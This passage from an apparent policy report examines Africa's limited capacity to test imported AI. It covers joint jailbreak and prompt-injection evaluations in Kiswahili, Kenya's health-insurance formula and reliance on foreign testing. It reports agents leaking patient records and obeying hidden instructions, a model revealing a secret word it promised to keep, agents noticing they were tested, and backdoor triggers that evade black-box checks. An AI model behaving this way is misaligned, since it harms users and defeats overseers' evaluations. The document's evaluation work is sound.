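Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of these programmes as of December 2025. None renews automatically. Amazon's research credits last twelve months. Google's expire at the end of each cycle, and applicants must compete for new ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long its support lasts and decides whether to renew it. Anthropic supports individual projects and requires a new application for each. None of the commercial providers discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, whereas the Lacuna Fund, a charity-backed scheme that helped pay for IrokoBench, requires open data and public results. African ownership of the hardware hasn't changed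 this so far, because Cassava Technologies has no documented programme for AI researchers.

These terms suit a single paper better than continuous testing. Suppose a team's twelve months of credits run out in January, and the developer replaces its model in February. The team can't repeat its test until another application succeeds, and by then people may have been using the new model for months.

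Although the rules are undisclosed, no provider blocked a paper or cut off a team in any of the twelve case descriptions. Uhura's team published independently even though OpenAI supplied credits and employed several of the co-authors. Adan and colleagues worry that researchers who need a company's goodwill may avoid findings that would annoy it. That is plausible, but their documents couldn't reveal studies that researchers decided not to do.

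A government could avoid the credit system by paying for access. At the prices assumed earlier, model fees for a year of testing in five languages come to about $16,800. Adan and colleagues' coding supports this solution, because they count the cloud services that the SAfriSenti team paid for as under the team's control. But a paying customer still has to follow the provider's usage policy, and red-teaming can look just like abuse. A tester who sends a thousand requests for information about lethal doses may lose the account before the test is finished. Some researchers have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith.

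### The first joint test, November 2024

Governments share testing most visibly through the joint exercises of the international network that Kenya belongs to. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, a trial run in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages.

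The three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems and got different scores, including 89.9% for Singapore and 96.4% for the Americans. After comparing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how long it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test and 73.3 in the British team's. The American score was higher largely because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

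If small choices like these can shift a result by six to nine points, whoever makes them has a good deal of influence over what the public learns. The three institutes could correct the mathematics score because each had run the test. A partner with only the transcripts might have suspected a fault but couldn't have rerun the test to check.

The American institute ran the language test. The model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but the institute had supplied worked examples of reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in that analysis.

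### The multilingual test, February 2025

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Of the 699 prompts, 251 were jailbreaks and similar tricks, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property.

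The prompts came from existing datasets by Meta, the industry consortium MLCommons and a Japanese research institute. In one prompt, the user asks whether they may run a DNA test on a lock of hair from Masakichi Tagawa of Kaigan-cho. Japan's team translated the Japanese dataset for the other countries. Singapore's institute ran the tests, wrote the grading guide and led the analysis. Kenyan staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers.

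On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and 73.7% of the other's. For both models, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the share in English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points, depending on the type of harm. In each of Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaks.

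Vij and colleagues name the two models but label their results only as Model A and Model B. A Kenyan official choosing between them therefore can't tell which did worse, the most useful fact for a buyer. The exercise was mainly about methods, and anonymity may have made it easier for the institutes to cooperate, but Kenya did not lead the exercise that set this rule.

The Kenyan team's chapter has no scores, but it contains details that only a Kiswahili reader would catch. One answer began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), and the AI judge recorded that the model hadn't refused. In another case, a model promised not to reveal a secret word and then included it in the answer. Some answers just repeated the question.

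The Kenyan graders' "annotation" also determined the published score for each Kiswahili answer, because the grader's judgment overrode the AI judge's when the two disagreed. However, the graders worked within categories that Singapore had turned into grading rules.

### The agent test, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents' actions instead of conversation. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email program or a payment service, and graders judged everything it did. To pass a malicious task, the agent had to refuse outright. On harmless tasks, it could fail by refusing, leaking information or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 156 tasks in each language, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The UK's institute led a separate set of cybersecurity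 tests.

This time Kenya's staff helped design the test. They wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for those tasks. They also translated the whole set into Kiswahili and graded the results. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and wrote the grading guides.

The Kiswahili appendix gives pass rates for two agents, a large closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B). Converted into numbers of tasks, they are:

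| Kind of task in Kiswahili | Passed by Model A | Passed by Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request: fraud | 25 of 64 | 12 of 64 |
| Malicious request: leaking information | 6 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Harmless request, hidden instruction: fraud | 13 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Harmless request, hidden instruction: leaking information | 17 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Harmless but risky request | 18 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
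| All tasks | 79 of 156 (50.6%) | 31 of 156 (19.9%) |

These rates are close to the averages of 46% and 23% across all the languages. In one failure that would particularly interest a health ministry, Model A handed over patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented. The appendix doesn't give separate results for Kenya's ten tasks, so readers can't tell how the agents handled the dangers Kenya had chosen to add.

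Two AI judges also graded the agents. In Kiswahili, the first judge's grades differed from the Kenyan graders' on 37.7% of tasks and the second's on 41.6%. (The main text gives 36% as the first judge's highest disagreement rate in any language, so one of the two figures is slightly off.) The second judge's developer claims support only for English. Using it was reasonable in a study of how well AI judges work, but someone designing a test to protect Kenyans would be unlikely to pick it. Choosing the judge is the most practical form of framework authority, because it can matter more than the wording of the tasks.

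Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring worked worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of people with the least control over it. They don't claim that one caused the other, and the February results are a reason for caution. In that exercise, the AI judge's disagreement with humans was highest in Japanese, although Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests. In Kiswahili it was below 5%. But the February graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. In July the organisers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet, so the July figures are probably a better guide to how far an AI judge and an independent Kiswahili reader would differ, at least on agent tasks.

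### Did Kenya choose its role?

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
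| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Canada's institute is well funded, yet its staff translated, graded and analysed answers much as Kenya's did, so wealth alone doesn't explain the countries' roles. Canada could surely have run a model, so it probably either chose its role or accepted it for convenience. Kenya may have done the same. The published reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues stress that "not documented" means that something wasn't reported, not that it didn't happen.

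Having one institute run all ten languages on one platform was also a sensible way to keep the scores comparable, because the first exercise had shown how easily small differences in settings change them. But this doesn't explain why a country should run no tests. In February 2025, Australia reran the Mandarin test and Japan reran the Japanese one to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. A Kenyan rerun of the Kiswahili test would have been just as useful and wouldn't have affected the main comparison.

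More importantly, Canada's institute can start its own test as soon as a joint exercise ends, while Kenya's has no published budget and no known computing power. Two countries can therefore take the same role in a joint test, one to share the work and the other because it can't do more. Only the people involved can say which was true of Kenya, and Adan and colleagues plan to interview them.

Kenya's part in setting the network's methods is also hard to see. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's institute (UK AISI), lists recent papers on method by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France, but none by Kenya's. At the same time, the network (now abbreviated NAAIMES) published its first guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends checking automated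 scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which Kiswahili testers need to do. But it covers only existing tests and not how to build new ones, a serious omission for a country whose languages and illnesses appear in few existing tests.

The network's members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Following that principle would help Kenya, but the published report on the July 2025 agent test doesn't identify the models, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the test.

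### What an independent evaluator needs to see

AEF-1 sets the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for query access, computing power, time and control over the work. It applies to one evaluation at a time. Access to the model's internal workings is desirable but not required.

Adan and colleagues used these conditions to identify where the eight African evaluations fell short. Kenya's roles in the joint tests fell short most clearly, since its staff had no documented access of their own to the models and worked within other people's rules. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest to meeting the conditions, and lacked only money or volunteers. For Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, the recorded shortcoming is that nobody had established lasting access. That requirement is Adan and colleagues' own addition, and it seems stricter than AEF-1 itself. A team can do one thorough evaluation on credits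 that expire the following month, and Adan and colleagues concede elsewhere that time-limited access may be enough for that. Requiring lasting access makes sense for a regulator, which has to watch a product for years, but a university team could do without it.

Black-box access satisfies AEF-1's minimum and can put a useful upper limit on how often a system gives dangerous answers. Suppose the ministry's chatbot answers 699 questions without one dangerous mistake. If those questions are a fair sample of what patients ask, the ministry can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.43% (3 divided by 699). If patients ask 100,000 questions a month, up to about 430 of the answers could still be dangerous.

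Other faults are much harder to find from outside. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. If the phrase is three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, too many for any tester to try. A researcher with access to the model's parameters has ways to narrow the search, though none is certain to succeed.

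A black-box tester may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters if a second company plans to use the same model without the filter. The tester cannot find out whether the model saw the test questions during training, which can raise its score. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private, but anyone who tests through an API sends the questions to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to train on them.

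Agents can also notice that they are being tested. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases in which Model A appeared to realise it was in a simulation, and at least five for Model B. They could count these cases because the agents wrote down their reasoning. If an agent noticed the test but didn't write that down, its good behaviour would look the same as that of an agent that hadn't noticed.

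Draft EU rules would give officials more access, letting them inspect a model's parameters, the computers it runs on and anything else the developer's own employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the draft rules and argues that some large-scale risks can't be found through an API alone. Most of the ministry's worries are more ordinary, and for these it needs permission to test the finished service much more than access to the inside of the model.

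### How far open-weight models help

Once a tester has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take it back or quietly replace it. Testers can examine its internal workings, attack it as often as they like and repeat the test years later. All three joint exercises used at least one such model. In July 2025, France ran its own variation of the test on a model it hosted, and South Korea compared several open-weight models of different sizes.

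Kenya could do the same, starting with the February 2025 test. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat it, but Kenya hardly needs one, because both models are open-weight and Vij and colleagues say the datasets and scoring methods are publicly available on Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing platform.

The test would cost little, about $1,070 in total. Gemma 2 27B has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100 GPU. If it writes 1,000 tokens per answer at a slow 30 tokens a second, 699 answers take about six and a half hours. At $3 an hour, the GPU would cost about $20. Paying two people to grade every answer in Kiswahili would cost roughly $1,050. If the team also tested Mistral Large, it could tell the health ministry which of the two models did worse in Kiswahili.

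The team could also use newer and more local tests. About 1,400 of the tests in GSMA's African safety benchmark are in Swahili, and a Kenyan university could run them all on a downloaded model without asking a developer or a foreign institute for permission.

Larger models need more equipment. Llama-3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at the same precision, so a team might rent two servers with eight chips each, at around $48 an hour. It would be cheaper to pay a hosting company that already runs the model. If that company closed the account, the team could move to another host, which isn't possible when only the developer offers a model.

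Brookings doubts that openness solves the problem, because developers alone decide what to share and can change their minds. The essay's examples include OpenAI, which became more secretive as it grew. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher interviewed for the essay, said his requests for model access were met with scepticism. Governments can also restrict access. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. The rule would not have covered models that anyone could already download, and the next administration dropped it before it took effect.

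The essay advises African researchers to offer skills that developers lack, such as testing in African languages, in return for access. Kenya's experience with the joint tests gives some reason to doubt that this will work. Kenyan staff offered such skills and got more say over the questions, but there is no record that they got to run the models.

The main limit of open-weight models is that testing one reveals little about a different model. If the ministry's chatbot uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, a thorough study of Gemma won't show what the chatbot would advise for a feverish child. The ministry could avoid this problem by favouring suppliers whose chatbots are built on open-weight models and requiring them to name the exact version. A Nairobi university could then download the same model and test it whenever it liked. To test the finished service, it would still need the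 purchase contract to grant access.

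## The third explanation: existing tests look for the wrong dangers

A team with enough money and full access to a model can still test it for the wrong thing. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) argues that AI safety institutes are making this mistake when it comes to Africa. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy. She wrote in July 2026, just after the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, where the safety session covered how to make national rules compatible rather than how to define safety.

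### Orembo's argument

The core of the argument is short:

1. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risk. They ask whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a cyberattack, deceive its evaluators or act on its own in unsafe ways.
2. Many of the harms that Africans suffer come from deployment risk, which varies from one society to another.
3. So a model can pass every one of the institutes' tests and still harm people in a new country, because their circumstances differ even though the model is the same.

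Orembo accepts that the dangers in the first premise are real, but objects that they crowd out more ordinary ones, such as credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that people can't refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. She calls this "slow violence", meaning harm that builds up gradually and rarely makes the news.

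The first premise is somewhat too strong, because in the joint tests of 2025 the institutes also tested models in Kiswahili on privacy, ordinary crime and fraud. Orembo's conclusion still follows, because the testers graded what a model wrote or did in a simulation, and nobody followed what happened to real people afterwards.

The examples also call for different remedies. If a translation model turns a drug's name into a poison, a test in the right language will catch the error. A lender's credit score may not involve an advanced AI model, so no safety institute would have examined it. The problem with an identity programme that people can't refuse is the compulsion, which would remain even if the system never made a mistake.

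### Kenya's health insurance formula

Kenya has a well-documented case much like Orembo's welfare example. In October 2024 the government replaced its hospital insurance fund with the Social Health Authority (SHA). Households pay 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of KSh 300 (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct the money from salaries, but about 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and have no payslips. The SHA predicts these workers' incomes with a formula that uses 43 facts about the household, such as what the roof is made of and whether anyone owns a radio.

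Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* describes how journalists rebuilt the formula to see how well it worked. The SHA answered their request for information only after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to, and it disclosed the variables and the type of formula but not the weights. The journalists therefore obtained the 2021 household survey that the SHA had used to train the formula. They estimated the weights from 80% of the households, then tested the rebuilt formula on the other 20% by comparing its predictions with the consumption the survey recorded for each household.

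The rebuilt formula explained 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones. This share, called R-squared, can be used to estimate roughly how far the formula misjudges the poorest and richest households. On average, a linear regression places a household that is *z* standard deviations below the mean only R² × *z* below it. A rural household two standard deviations below the mean would therefore appear to be only 0.92 below it (0.46 × 2), which is much less poor than it is. Rich households would likewise appear less rich than they are.

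Among the poorest households, the formula overestimated consumption in 80% of cases. An overestimate doesn't always raise the charge, because the KSh 300 minimum covers every income up to about KSh 10,900. A family that earns KSh 6,000 pays the same even if the formula puts its income at KSh 10,000. The journalists' second test, which sorted households into income bands, is a better guide to overcharging. The formula put 54% of low-income households in the right band and nearly half in one that was too high. One elderly farming couple in Murang'a County sometimes skipped meals, but they had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational school between them. The formula would have charged them more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

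These figures come from a reconstruction, and the SHA may have made undisclosed adjustments. The journalists also used survey answers rather than the answers people give when they register, and they didn't compare the formula with other ways of setting premiums. Nyambura (2026) reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the SHA maintains its tool is equitable and protects low-income households.

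Shortly before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned the SHA that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and recommended a way for people to contest its predictions, according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026). David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, said the government knew it had to choose whom to misjudge. It chose to overcharge some poor people, reasoning that they could appeal, whereas a rich person who paid too little would never complain, so the scheme's fairness depended on appeals.

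Few people seem to be paying. At the end of March 2026, the scheme had 12.6 million principal members in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors in total, according to SHA figures in an Africa Check guide republished as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). If employers were paying for everyone in the formal sector, only about 600,000 informal members, or 5%, would be contributing. Some of the others may distrust the scheme or be unable to afford any contribution, so the formula can't be blamed for all the missing payments.

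The case is strong evidence for Orembo's point that an ordinary system can do great harm without any of the abilities that safety institutes worry about. But it is weak evidence about imported AI systems, because the formula hardly counts as one. World Bank economists helped develop the method in the 1990s, and foreign-funded consultants advised on the design, but the data and the decisions were Kenyan. Consultants also tested the system before the launch and the government went ahead anyway, so a lack of testing was not the problem.

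### What safety rules take for granted

Orembo also claims that safety rules written in rich countries assume a "safe background": working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet, formal jobs that generate records, and a press able to expose failures. She argues that a duty to publish a transparency report, for example, does little to protect people unless a journalist reads the report and a regulator or court can then act.

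Kenya has more of this background than her general description suggests. The Ombudsman forced the SHA to answer, and the press published its findings in May 2026, 19 months after the launch. In November 2026 the High Court struck down a 2% fee in the same insurance scheme because the government hadn't consulted the public properly, though it gave the government 120 days to fix the problem, according to a court report also published as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). A surgeon from Nakuru had brought the case, which shows that a Kenyan court will intervene in such a scheme when somebody sues. It didn't concern the income formula, which was still in use that month.

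Much of the continent also lacks reliable electricity and enough health workers. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show how far African conditions differ from those that test designers usually assume. For example, a rule that a nurse must check a chatbot's advice offers no protection in a clinic with no nurse on duty.

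The state itself may also cause the harm. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes how networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote pro-government messages during Kenya's 2024 tax protests, and how the government ordered an internet shutdown. A testing body inside a government like that could probably examine a foreign chatbot freely, but it might be much more reluctant to examine the government's own systems.

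### Catastrophes under African conditions

Ireri and colleagues also think existing tests neglect Africa, but they are concerned with disasters. They define a severe AI risk as one that could lead to critical harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Thousands of casualties over several months would count, as would hundreds within weeks.

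The threshold is a share of GDP because leading developers set theirs at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a much larger share of some countries' economies than of others'.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | A $200 billion loss compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 times |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 times |

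A developer that prepares only for losses of $200 billion could overlook a disaster that ruined Kenya. But a threshold of 5% of GDP isn't always stricter than a fixed dollar amount. California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold at $1 billion, which is less than 5% of GDP for any country with an economy larger than $20 billion, including Kenya.

To fall into this category, the harm must also be sudden and on a scale it would not have reached without advanced AI.

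Ireri and colleagues trace how such harm could arise by dividing risk into hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the people and systems it can reach). They illustrate this with the World Health Organization's campaign against malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which attacked the same hazard in much the same way everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health services were weaker and more people were at risk.

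One of the AI dangers they mention is incitement to mass violence. For example, an armed group could use a chatbot to write messages calling for attacks on a neighbouring community.

| Part of the risk | In this example | Who could assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model writes persuasive incitement in local languages | Red-teamers with access to the model |
| Vulnerability | Old grievances, few fact-checkers and slow police | Conflict analysts and local officials |
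| Exposure | People hear the messages by radio, text message or word of mouth, even if they are offline | Broadcasters, phone companies and community groups |

A model test covers only the first row. It could show that the chatbot refuses such requests in English but complies in a local language, which a developer could then fix. It couldn't show how many people would hear the messages or act on them. The analysts would also have to show that the harm would not happen without AI before they could call the risk severe. That is difficult because broadcasters in Rwanda incited mass killing by radio in 1994 without AI. The analysts might argue that a small group could now use AI to produce convincing messages in twenty languages within a day, which would once have taken a large staff.

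Ireri and colleagues describe two mistakes that lead testers to miss such risks. In the "framing trap", an idea they take from earlier work on fairness in machine learning, testers examine a model's output without considering the people and institutions around it. In the "portability trap", they assume that what worked in one society will work in another. Both mistakes could occur with the Kenyan health ministry's chatbot. Graders would fall into the framing trap if they marked "call an ambulance" as correct without asking whether the mother can get one. The ministry would fall into the portability trap if it then relied on a good score from London, where an ambulance would come.

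### Everyday harm or catastrophe?

Orembo agrees with Ireri and colleagues that a test result depends on where people use the system, but they disagree about which dangers to test for first. Kenya's insurance formula would be near the top of Orembo's list, but Ireri and colleagues wouldn't count it as a severe risk because it isn't advanced AI and its harm is gradual.

It would also fall far short of the economic threshold. One health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of her clients had to pay KSh 650 a month, which is KSh 350 more than the minimum premium. If the SHA overcharged all 12.6 million informal members by that much, and they all paid, the total would be about $400 million a year, or 0.3% of Kenya's GDP. The same volunteer said that people were dying because they couldn't afford treatment, but nobody has counted such deaths. Even if there were a thousand over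 ten years, Ireri and colleagues would treat them as a "societal impact" that requires other methods.

That is a reasonable way to limit a research programme, but it would be a poor guide to public spending, since a government has to care about a thousand deaths whether they occur over a week or a decade. Orembo's priorities carry the opposite risk, because a health ministry that looked only at the complaints it already receives would have no warning of harms that hadn't yet happened.

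### What the UN's scientific panel found

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and eight of its forty members are African. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It agrees with Orembo on the main point, that evaluators must examine the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and "not the model alone".

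The panel also finds the Global South disproportionately exposed to AI risks. It blames reliance on foreign software, a limited ability to respond to harm, and gaps in data that make systems perform worse in local conditions. Orembo reports this finding accurately, but she also says the panel found AI systems "least predictable" in low-resource environments. The panel says only that systems perform worse there, and poor performance can still be predictable.

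Orembo's most alarming example comes from the panel. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. It also notes that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. In East Africa, for example, a scammer might use a local language and a mobile money service.

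But the panel gives model risk at least as much space as Orembo's concerns. It warns about cyberattacks, deception and loss of control, and it says the Global South is especially vulnerable to AI misuse because countries there have fewer ways to limit the damage.

### Why tests for dangerous capabilities still matter

That vulnerability is a good reason not to dismiss the institutes' work as a concern of rich countries. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the disease could spread to Africa, where overstretched hospitals would struggle to contain it. An attack on widely used software would also affect the African banks and ministries that depend on it. A model that can give working instructions for a weapon in London can also give them in Nairobi, so Africans can benefit from a test they took no part in. However, the model's safeguards may be weaker in African languages.

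Ireri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. They find no specifically African form of it, because developers everywhere use the same mathematics and similar designs. African languages and conditions might expose a fault that testers elsewhere missed, but the fault would be present everywhere.

Deployment harms often need a response other than model testing. Dias lists audits, certification and impact assessments among the other ways to check AI, and the United Nations panel adds incident reports and monitoring after release. For Kenya's insurance formula, an auditor could visit a random sample of 400 poor households each year, measure what they consume and compare it with what the SHA charges them. A sample of that size would give the share of overcharged households to within about five percentage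 points. The SHA would also need a deadline for answering appeals and a duty to refund people, because an audit alone would not lower anyone's bill. The panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but says that their users rarely measure the effects, so it is uncertain how well such measures work.

Redress can't replace testing when a mistake can kill. An appeal can't undo the harm to a patient who gets the wrong drug because of a bad translation, so somebody has to test the translation before a clinic uses it. For the health ministry's chatbot, having clinicians grade its answers would be only the first check. After launch, the ministry could phone a few hundred parents whom the chatbot had told to take a child to a clinic and ask whether they went, whether the clinic was open and whether the child got treatment.

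## The case for relying on tests done elsewhere

A country's inability to test imported AI is a problem only if it needs to do its own testing. Kenya doesn't repeat the wing-strength tests on new airliners or the clinical trials of every medicine it imports. It relies mostly on work that manufacturers and foreign regulators have already done, and few people criticize it for that. If AI is similar, African governments could leave most testing to developers and well-funded institutes and spend their own money on other needs, such as hiring nurses.

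### Why repeat a test?

A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is the same everywhere, so one good study of it should be enough for all countries. By the earlier estimate, such a study takes twenty specialists two weeks and costs $160,000. If all 54 African countries ran their own, they would spend a total of $8.6 million and keep those twenty people busy for two years, mostly to confirm what the first study had found.

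Rich countries face the same shortage of experts. Emer Cooke, head of the European Union's medicines agency, said in 2024, "No one single agency can do it all alone." Her remark is quoted in a presentation on sharing regulatory work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2024).

Relying on foreign tests can also ease the problems of developers controlling access to their models and of tests examining the wrong things. A developer has more reason to open its models to the American or British government than to a Kenyan ministry, so foreign testers may get better access than Kenyan testers could. Kenyan staff who don't have to repeat those tests can study how clinics use the model.

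UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a version of this argument in Geneva in July 2026, as reported in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He said that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility, and that incompatible rules raise costs and protect nobody. But he also wants a global fund to build skills and computing power in developing countries, so he is not asking them to leave testing to others permanently.

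### The cost of waiting

Guterres pointed out in the same speech that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most. Bill Gates, whose foundation is one of the largest funders of AI in African health care, fears that AI will spread just as slowly. In Rwanda that month, he said it would be "a great injustice" if only rich countries benefited, and that tools to help health workers "will save many, many lives", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

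The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda, who often has to decide whether a family can treat a fever at home. She usually has no laboratory test to use or doctor to consult. Gates thinks a phone with AI could help her recognise a dangerous pattern and know when to refer a patient. Without an AI tool, even an imperfect one, many of her patients would get no specialist advice.

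That shortage won't end soon. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that Rwanda has about one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends four. At the current pace, Rwanda would need 180 years to close the gap, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI*.

Governments, companies and donors are already acting on this argument. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced a joint programme with the Gates Foundation to reach 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028. Its $50 million budget averages $50,000 per clinic, though part of it is technology and technical help rather than cash. It is starting in Rwanda and should spread to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI team up to pilot AI solutions*. Gioino's *Gates Foundation and MTN launch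 AI maternal health platform* (2026) reports that the foundation and the phone company MTN plan to spend $25 million over four years on an AI service for 500,000 pregnant women and mothers in Nigeria.

Rwanda also signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic in February 2026. The company will support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and give government programmers training, API credits and access to its Claude models. The agreement also covers schools, with 2,000 Claude licences for Rwandan educators and an AI learning companion in eight African countries. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said the aim was to "design and deploy AI solutions that can be applied at a national level". The Ministry of ICT and Innovation also promises in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* that the AI will be "locally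 relevant".

None of these people argues against local testing. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years and called for doctors, farmers and teachers to learn how to evaluate AI tools. But testing isn't a category in its published budget, which gives 40% each to health and education and 10% each to farming and to groundwork such as language data. The announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic don't name an outside evaluator either. The five-language test estimated earlier would cost $191,000 a year, about 0.04% of the foundation's planned annual spending on AI.

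Delaying a health system to test it can lead to more deaths than the test prevents. Suppose a health chatbot prevents ten deaths a month if it works well, but causes ten a month if it has a serious fault, which nobody would notice for a year. Suppose the chance of such a fault is 10%, and a test before launch would catch it. Launching without the test would then cause 12 deaths on average (10% of 120), while each month of testing would lead to nine deaths that the chatbot could have prevented (90% of ten). A one-month test would therefore be worth the wait, but a three-month test, with 27 deaths, would not. If the chance of a fault were 25%, a health ministry could justify waiting up to four months.

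The numbers are invented, and only trials in clinics can show how much good such tools do. Still, the calculation suggests that the harm from delay is a stronger reason to test quickly than to skip testing. Two clinicians could grade the 699 answers in the earlier example in under two weeks, and the ministry could train its staff in the meantime. A few weeks' delay matters less in schools, because a pupil who gets an AI tutor a month late can often make up the lost learning.

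The Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, conceded that AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

### How reliance works for medicines

The formal term among medicines regulators for using one another's work is "reliance". Under WHO's definition, which appears in IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a regulator "gives significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution in reaching its own decision, but remains "responsible and accountable" for that decision.

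A regulator that relies on foreign assessments may still do some of the work itself. Under *recognition*, it accepts a foreign decision with little or no review. In an *abridged* review, it starts from the foreign assessment and concentrates on what is different or uncertain in its own market. Regulators can also divide the work from the start, as several do by accepting a single audit of a device manufacturer instead of each sending inspectors.

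One of WHO's own schemes shows the steps. For a malaria medicine, it would go roughly like this:

1. WHO examines the trial data and inspects the factory.
2. The manufacturer applies to sell the medicine in an African country and agrees to let WHO share its reports.
3. WHO sends the national regulator the full reports, with nothing blacked out.
4. The national regulator confirms that the product is the same, considers local conditions and makes its own decision, normally within 90 days.
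5. WHO tells the regulator about later changes to the medicine.

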